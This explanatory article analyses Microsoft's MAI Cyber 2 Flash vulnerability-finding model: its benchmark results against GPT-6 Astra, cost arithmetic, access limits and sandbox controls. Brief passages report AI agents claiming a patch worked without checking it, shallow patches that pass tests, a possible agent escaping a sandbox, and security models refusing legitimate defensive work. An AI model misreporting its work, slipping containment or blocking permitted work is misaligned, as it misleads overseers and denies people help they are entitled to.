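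The harness could matter as much. *CyberGym-E2E* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses, and the model solved 10.6% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. OpenHands tended to load entire files into the context window, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines and kept a to-do list. TrustList doesn't name the harness for either November model. If Microsoft used one it had tuned for its own model, that could easily explain a gap of six tasks.

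### The 92 tasks that Microsoft left out

For both models, Microsoft left out the tasks that overlapped with its own model's training data, about one in ten of the original 905. The June version of the benchmark has 920 tasks, and TrustList doesn't explain the missing 15. Microsoft may have used a different version or been unable to run some tasks.

Removing the 92 was the right decision because a model trained on a patch could recall where the flaw was without analysing the code. The exclusion rules out the simplest explanation for the high score, that the model had memorised answers Microsoft knew were in its training data. Disclosing the number also lets readers judge the size of the problem.

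A search for overlap doesn't rule out every kind of memorization. It can miss a discussion of the same flaw in different words. The training data may also include other flaws from the same programs, and the benchmark gives credit for any flaw an agent finds. Training on a program's history is a legitimate advantage for a security tool, but that advantage may not carry over to a customer's private code, which wasn't in the training data.

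Microsoft also could not check OpenAI's training data. Astra may have been trained on some of the remaining 813 answers. If so, the exclusion made the test slightly unfair to Microsoft's model.

The benchmark's creators checked for memorisation by comparing each model's results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones, so it apparently gained nothing from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 21.7% of the older flaws and 13.0% of the newer ones, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this larger gap from chance, probably because few of the flaws were new enough. The results suggest that memorisation isn't a major problem, but the test covered older models and couldn't detect an effect as small as the difference between the two November scores.

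### How the cost falls below 2%

According to TrustList, Microsoft's cost comparison uses these list prices per million tokens, with the rival's prices taken from Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

| | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1 |
| Output | $0.50 | $50 |

Cached input is text that the model processed at an earlier step. The provider can store the results, so it charges less when the agent sends the same text again. The discount matters a lot for agents because they resend most of their context at every step.

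Each of Microsoft's prices is exactly one hundredth of the corresponding Astra price. If both models used the same number of each type of token, Microsoft's would cost 1% as much. The "less than 2%" figure would therefore still hold if Microsoft's model used up to about twice as many tokens.

Suppose Astra needs 100,000 tokens of new input, two million of cached input and 50,000 of output for a task (invented figures).

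| | GPT-6 Astra | MAI Cyber 2 Flash, same tokens | MAI Cyber 2 Flash, twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.00 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Cached input | $2.00 | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| Output | $2.50 | $0.025 | $0.05 |
| **Total** | **$5.50** | **$0.055** | **$0.11** |

The limit of twice the tokens applies only if the mix of input and output tokens stays the same. If the small model read as much code as Astra in this example but reasoned at greater length, it could produce a little over three times the output and still cost 2% as much.

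This saving matters far more than the difference in scores. The June tests limited each task to $10. At the November prices, $10 buys 200,000 output tokens from Astra and 20 million from MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Extra spending can raise scores considerably, as when Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 37.9% to 62.6% without the limit.

However, *CyberGym-E2E* found that agents usually repeated their mistakes when they simply retried a failed task. A second attempt helped more when the agent received a summary of the first and an explanation of what had gone wrong, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.1% to 41.2%. A harness that provides such feedback would make the best use of a cheap model.

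### What the price means for customers

TrustList notes that Microsoft's figures describe the cost of offline evaluation (tests run outside the product), not a customer's bill. Customers can't buy the model's tokens through a general API, so the list price is mainly useful for comparison, but many companies do pay Astra's price.

List prices also differ from what the models cost to run. Microsoft chose the price of its own model, while Astra's price includes whatever profit OpenAI and Microsoft earn on it. The small model is surely much cheaper to run, but the ratio of running costs could be well above or below one hundredth.

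The saving would shrink further if MDASH continued to send difficult work to a large model. In the example above, 100 tasks would cost $550 with Astra alone. If the small model did 90 of them at $0.11 each and Astra did the other ten at $5.50 each, the total would be about $65, or 12% of the Astra-only cost. Astra's ten tasks would account for $55 of that total.

Microsoft's own prices have also dropped quickly. Europa Press reported an 86% cut, and the new output price is $0.50 per million tokens, so version 1.1 cost about $0.50 / 0.14 = $3.57. Because 86% is rounded, the earlier price could have been anywhere from about $3.45 to $3.70, a range that includes $3.50. Version 1.1 was three weeks old when Microsoft announced the lower price. Even at the earlier price, its output cost about 7% as much as Astra's.

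In July, Microsoft reported that the whole MDASH system cost about half as much as its previous version. The 98% saving it reported in November came from comparing one model with another on a benchmark, so it doesn't mean that customers' MDASH scans will become 98% cheaper.

### WebExploitBench and the missing rival

Microsoft also reported results on WebExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in running web applications. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced the benchmark with 15 real applications, including blogs, forums and online shops, each isolated so that the agent can't harm anyone's website. They contain 110 flaws in 17 categories. Some are access-control failures, such as a site letting one customer open another's account. CyberGym-E2E has no tasks of this kind.

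Of the 110 flaws, 56 were already public, 18 were real but undisclosed, and 36 were planted by the researchers. Nearly half were therefore absent from public reports when the benchmark was released. This makes memorisation less of a concern than with CyberGym-E2E, at least for models trained before that release.

TrustList reports scores of 40.4% for MAI Cyber 2 Flash and 38.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, with the same reasoning budget for both. Equal budgets make this the cleaner of the two comparisons, but its sample of 110 flaws is much smaller. The gap is about two flaws, and each score has a standard error of nearly five points, so this is another tie. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 110, so Microsoft may have averaged several runs or left out some of the flaws.

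Both models missed around 60% of the flaws, so WebExploitBench has more room than CyberGym-E2E to show future progress. It also measures the ability to exploit flaws, which attackers want. MAI Cyber 2 Flash's score of 40% means it can exploit a substantial share of the flaws in realistic web applications, at least under test conditions.

Microsoft's comparison does not include GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported on 5 November that OpenAI had released the model, a version of Astra for vulnerability research. In its announcement 12 days later, Microsoft compared its new model with the general version of Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. Microsoft promised results against GPT-6 Cyber in "the coming weeks", but none appear to be public as of 5 December.

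Twelve days is a short time to run and check a large evaluation, so the omission of GPT-6 Cyber doesn't suggest that Microsoft was hiding a bad result. But GPT-6 Cyber is the most important rival for a security team choosing a specialised model. If it clearly beats Astra on CyberGym-E2E, MAI Cyber 2 Flash will no longer match OpenAI's best model on that test, though it may still be better value.

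### False alarms, weak patches and other skills

Neither score measures how many false alarms the model raises. Every CyberGym-E2E task contains at least one real flaw, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model handles code without flaws. The agent can also test and discard many wrong ideas before it submits one that works.

False alarms can outnumber correct reports in a real scan because most code is sound. Suppose a company scans 1,000 components, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that detects 92% of the flawed components will find about nine. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990, it will produce about 50 wrong reports, so about five out of six reports will be false. A model with the same benchmark score could instead have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and produce only about one wrong report.

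MDASH's proof stage should remove many false alarms, but it works best for memory errors, the only kind that CyberGym-E2E covers. It may work less well for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a mistake in a shop's rules about who can see an order. Depthfirst recommends that evaluations also report the false-positive rate for each confirmed flaw, which would be especially useful to customers here.

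The benchmark's creators found that a small fraction of successful patches were shallow, meaning they added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake in place. In the program with five names, such a patch might reject number nine when the program displays a name but not when another function uses the same number to delete one. The task still counts as solved because the original input no longer causes a crash and the developers' tests pass. The researchers advise treating these patches as candidates for review. They also saw agents report that a patch worked without having checked it.

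The score doesn't depend on how serious a flaw is, so it doesn't measure how well the model triages flaws. A crash in a rarely used feature earns as much credit as a flaw that could let an attacker take over a server.

Microsoft's comparison doesn't cover all the abilities Astra has shown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another security benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Attacking a network takes many steps across many machines, while a CyberGym-E2E task involves a single program.

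A company that wants to scan its code cheaply may not need those abilities and may prefer a model without them. But "beats GPT-6 Astra's quality" overstates a tie on one benchmark.

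## Who can use MAI Cyber 2 Flash, and the reasons for limiting access

According to TrustList, Microsoft will offer MAI Cyber 2 Flash only inside its own security products, including MDASH. From mid-December 2026, it will automatically replace the existing model in MDASH's "MAI profile" for eligible customers. Microsoft isn't selling access through a general API, so programmers can't build the model into their own tools and outside researchers can't easily check the benchmark results.

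Customers who already use the MAI profile apparently won't have to do anything to get the new model. This is convenient, but it can make their results harder to interpret. If a company's weekly scan of its main program returns 12 findings one week and 19 the next, the code may have become worse, or the new model may have detected seven flaws that the old one missed. Rescanning the previous week's code with the new model would help show which explanation is right.

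Microsoft treated its new programming model, MAI Code 2, differently and released it to developers in the same week. Europa Press describes it as a model for everyday business programming that Microsoft hasn't yet optimised for harder work, such as fundamental scientific research. Programming and security models are closely related, and Microsoft made its first security model by fine-tuning a programming model. If a developer asked MAI Code 2 to look for the missing check in the program with five names, it would probably find it. Microsoft is therefore restricting the specialised model, which should do better on difficult flaws, while everyone can still use AI to find basic bugs.

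### Who counts as eligible

Microsoft hasn't publicly defined "eligible". It has explained how customers can request access to MDASH, but not what it checks before granting it. In June, it told interested organisations to contact their account representative. To use the first security model, customers needed access to MDASH and a further approval, according to Microsoft AI's model card.

David Weston told Axios in July that Microsoft would use its existing process for vetting customers and provisioning GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Microsoft therefore seems not to have designed a new check for the model. It isn't clear whether the existing process covers what code a company plans to scan or only confirms the company's identity. It also isn't clear whether Microsoft excludes particular countries or industries. Approved customers may still have to wait for GPUs.

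Access to MDASH has widened since May, when Microsoft (2026) described a private preview with a small set of customers. At the end of June, Microsoft (2026) was still inviting customers to sign up for a private preview. In September, the company added MDASH to Azure Government, its separate cloud for US government work, as MeriTalk reported.

| Date in 2026 | What Microsoft offered | To whom |
|---|---|---|
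| 12 May | MDASH, limited private preview | A small set of customers |
| 2 June | MDASH, expanded preview | Eligible organisations and selected security partners |
| 27 July | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH | Selected MDASH customers, after review and approval |
| 8 September | MDASH preview in Azure Government | Selected US government customers and authorised partners |
| Mid-December (planned) | MAI Cyber 2 Flash, first rollout | Eligible customers |

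The rules for the security models themselves have loosened less. Microsoft allowed the first model to run only inside MDASH, but it plans to use the new one more generally in its security products. The automatic replacement also suggests that existing users won't need to apply again, although Microsoft may not consider everyone it approved for the earlier model eligible. 凤凰网's account of a Reuters report describes the first users as a small group without giving a number, which is consistent with TrustList's "eligible customers". Neither description suggests that the December rollout will open the model to everyone.

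### Why Microsoft built the model and why it limits access

Explaining why Microsoft wanted its own security models, Suleyman and Gallot argued in July that finding flaws had become so cheap that companies could no longer scan their code only occasionally and delay patching it. They considered token costs the main constraint on defenders, who need to scan constantly. Microsoft likewise argued for protection that is effective, always available and affordable on a large scale.

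Microsoft also had a commercial reason. Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception* points out that Microsoft is expanding its own family of models to depend less on expensive frontier models. Reducing that dependence would make sense even if the number of vulnerabilities had stayed the same.

Microsoft AI wrote in the first model's model card that the ability to find and verify vulnerabilities is critical for defenders but dangerous in the hands of criminals. The company therefore trained the model to avoid offensive work and restricted access to reduce the remaining risk.

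Neither Europa Press nor TrustList reports why Microsoft limited access to MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft's July explanation was about a different model with weaker measured abilities, so it shouldn't be taken as the company's stated reason for the November rules.

The July explanation also conflicts somewhat with Microsoft's reason for building the model. Suleyman and Gallot wanted security models that "help all of us harden the software the world runs on". A model limited to selected customers can help everyone else only indirectly, when those customers fix software that other people also use.

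### How other companies restrict their security models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also limit access to their most capable security tools, but in different ways. Anthropic began in April with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

In November Anthropic divided access differently. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

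| Model | Who gets access | Who decides | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Eligible customers of Microsoft's security products | Microsoft | The model runs only inside those products |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 Glasswing partners by May | Anthropic | Choice of partners |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The general public | No individual selection | Strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards |
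| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply | Anthropic | Review of applicants |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Select customers | OpenAI | Choice of customers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Users of CodeMender | Google | The model works inside CodeMender |

Google's arrangement is the most similar to Microsoft's, because its small security model also works inside a larger system. GPT-6 Cyber is closer to Mythos 5.2, because OpenAI mainly controls who gets the model.

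An advantage of Anthropic's division over Microsoft's is that a small firm that can't get Mythos can still use Fable for ordinary programming and for whatever security work the safeguards allow. The weakness is that the safeguards have to screen each request, often without information about who sent it. Safeguards that are too loose fail to stop attackers, and ones that are too strict block defenders, as happened when Google had to leave recent Anthropic models out of its Chrome test.

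Microsoft AI used both methods for its first model, releasing a cautious model to a small group of customers. According to the model card, some specialised security models are deliberately permissive, which raises the risk of misuse and accidental harm. Microsoft's approach was safer, but the model could refuse legitimate work even from customers who had already passed a review.

Governments can also restrict a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for voluntary early access for the government and disclaimed any licensing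 requirement, but Lawfare concludes that a licensing system now exists in practice. Neither Europa Press nor TrustList mentions a government role in Microsoft's rules for MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

### Do the limits stop attackers?

The simplest argument for limiting access is that criminals shouldn't get a cheap, effective tool for finding flaws. One objection is that they have alternatives. GPT-6 Astra matches MAI Cyber 2 Flash on Microsoft's own benchmark, and companies can already buy Astra through Azure. An attacker who got past Astra's safeguards would have roughly the same ability to find flaws, at least of the kind in that benchmark.

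The price still matters, however. In the earlier example, which used invented token counts, a task cost $5.50 with Astra and $0.11 with MAI Cyber 2 Flash, so an attacker with $1,000 could attempt about 180 tasks with Astra or about 9,000 with Microsoft's model. Criminal groups that search widely for any weak target would gain most from the lower price. A well-funded state agency that wants to break into one particular system can afford the expensive model, so limiting access to the cheaper one does much less to stop it.

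Snyk, which sells tools for securing code, made a broader objection in June. It argued that almost every useful security capability is dual use, and that bans leave defenders "with one hand behind their back" while attackers ignore the rules. This is a strong argument against banning a model outright, because defenders would lose it too. It applies less well to Microsoft's arrangement, because some defenders keep the model and an attacker would have to deceive Microsoft, take over a customer's account or steal the model to get it.

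Snyk's objection applies to the defenders Microsoft leaves out. Snyk also called for a proper framework for dual-use AI and criticised people who favour a ban because they can't work out access controls. Its argument is therefore compatible with some limits on access, provided ordinary defenders can meet the conditions.

### How much a head start is worth

Limiting access can also give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. AgentWiki, an anonymous wiki and so a weak source, reasonably argues that this advantage is temporary because other organisations may develop similar abilities independently.

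Open-weight models are the clearest threat to Microsoft's limits on access. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and run it on their own hardware, so the developer can't vet users or withdraw access. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Once an open-weight model is as good at finding flaws as MAI Cyber 2 Flash, those limits will no longer keep that ability from attackers.

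Suppose attackers get the open model in June, six months after the December rollout. If scanning takes a month and patching takes two, a customer that starts in December finishes with three months to spare. A company that Microsoft admits in May has only one month, so it will still be patching in June.

If Microsoft had released the model to everyone in December, a company left out of the limited release could have started scanning its code then, but so could attackers. Under the limits, both have to wait until June. The delay may protect the company for six months, but the company can't use that time to scan its own code with the model, and from June it has to find its flaws before attackers do.

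The head start also does little good if nobody installs the fixes. In November, maintainers of open-source projects already had thousands of reports without a known patch, and many organisations take weeks to install updates. More time before attackers catch up is useful to them only if they also get help with patching.

### Small firms and open-source maintainers

The way Microsoft grants access to MDASH favours large customers. Many small businesses buy Microsoft products online or through a reseller and have no account representative to contact. Microsoft can also reduce its risk more easily by approving a well-known bank than by investigating an unknown five-person firm, even if their intentions are equally good.

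Small firms benefit when larger organisations scan software that everyone uses. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, or a bank finds one in a popular encryption library, the patch protects small firms too. But nobody else is likely to scan the ordering system a small firm wrote for itself. The firm can use a general model for this, at a higher price and with more risk of refusals.

The problem is different for open-source maintainers because their code is public, so an outsider with a good model can scan it for them, as Anthropic has done on a large scale. Supporters of restricted access can fairly argue that such scanning can protect open-source software without giving the model to every volunteer.

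However, the volunteers then have to handle reports at a pace that someone else sets, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. With their own access, they could scan a change before releasing it. Any flaw they caught then would need no CVE number, emergency patch or update by users. Reports from outsiders usually arrive after people have installed the faulty version. The best compromise is probably to give maintainers of widely used projects access to a tool like MDASH, along with help in handling its findings.

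The access limits also slow independent research. A university team can't check Microsoft's claims because it can't run MAI Cyber 2 Flash against its rivals in a neutral harness. Microsoft could solve much of this problem by giving a few outside testers supervised access.

### Dependence on one vendor

Anyone who wants MAI Cyber 2 Flash has to use Microsoft's security products. MDASH connects to Microsoft Defender, GitHub and Azure DevOps, which is very convenient for a company that already uses those tools. A company that uses other suppliers may have to change how it works to get a cheaper model.

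MDASH reduces dependence on any single model, as Microsoft argued in June, but it moves some of that dependence to the harness. A customer may spend months writing plugins, setting permissions and connecting MDASH to its development tools, and can't easily move all of that work to a competitor.

Some customers may consider this a fair exchange, since a single supplier is easier to hold responsible when something fails. Jason Rader, the chief information security officer of Insight, told Microsoft that customers need innovation, but also confidence, governance and a partner they can rely on. Insight was one of the selected partners in the preview, so he isn't a neutral judge. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping copies of their findings, test inputs and patches outside MDASH, since these remain useful with any scanner.

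### What a product can prevent that vetting can't

Vetting lets Microsoft assess a customer when the customer applies, but it doesn't prevent an employee from misusing the model later or a criminal from stealing an approved account. If the customer had direct API access, either of them could send the model almost any request, and only the model's safeguards could block harmful ones.

Running the model inside a product gives Microsoft more ways to limit the damage. Suleyman and Gallot list several controls that MDASH provided with the first model:

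- Role-based access lets a customer decide which employees can use particular functions or see particular findings.
- Tenant isolation keeps each customer's data separate from that of other customers.
- Audit records let the customer check afterwards what happened.
- Sandboxes, closed test environments with no internet access, run the programs under examination.

The sandbox does the most to limit attacks. Suppose MDASH finds the missing check in the program with five names and requests name number nine to prove it. The test copy crashes inside the sandbox, but MDASH can't send the same request to a real shop's website. With an ordinary API, an attacker could connect the model to tools that send it.

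A sandbox also offers some protection against an agent that does something nobody asked for, although a flaw in the sandbox could let the agent out. Microsoft took a similar precaution with the first model, which Microsoft AI says was tested in an environment with no access to the internet or production systems.

The same card mentions additional guardrails that monitor and control how customers use the model within MDASH. Because the model runs on Microsoft's computers, the company could also cut off a customer who misused it. A company that offers a model through an API can also monitor requests and close accounts, so this part of the protection doesn't depend on offering the model only within a product.

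MDASH can't easily check whether a customer has a good reason to scan a particular program. An approved user could upload an open-source library, or source code stolen from another company, and scan it for flaws. MDASH might then return a proven flaw along with the input that triggers it. The sandbox doesn't stop the user from trying that input on systems outside it.

Microsoft could require customers to show that they own the code they scan, but this would block a lot of legitimate work, because most companies use open-source libraries written by others and need to check them. A better rule might allow such scans but limit who can see the proofs, and flag unusual patterns, such as a small retailer scanning a power plant's software.

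The findings also need protection, because a list of a company's unpatched flaws, with working proofs, would be very valuable to an attacker. Role-based access helps because most developers need to see only the flaws in their own part of the code.

These controls suit code scanning better than they suit agents that work on live systems, another use Microsoft has in mind for MAI Cyber 2 Flash. An agent can't update a live website from a sandbox that has no connection to it. Microsoft would need other limits for such agents, such as a short list of permitted changes, a person's approval for risky ones and a quick way to undo mistakes.
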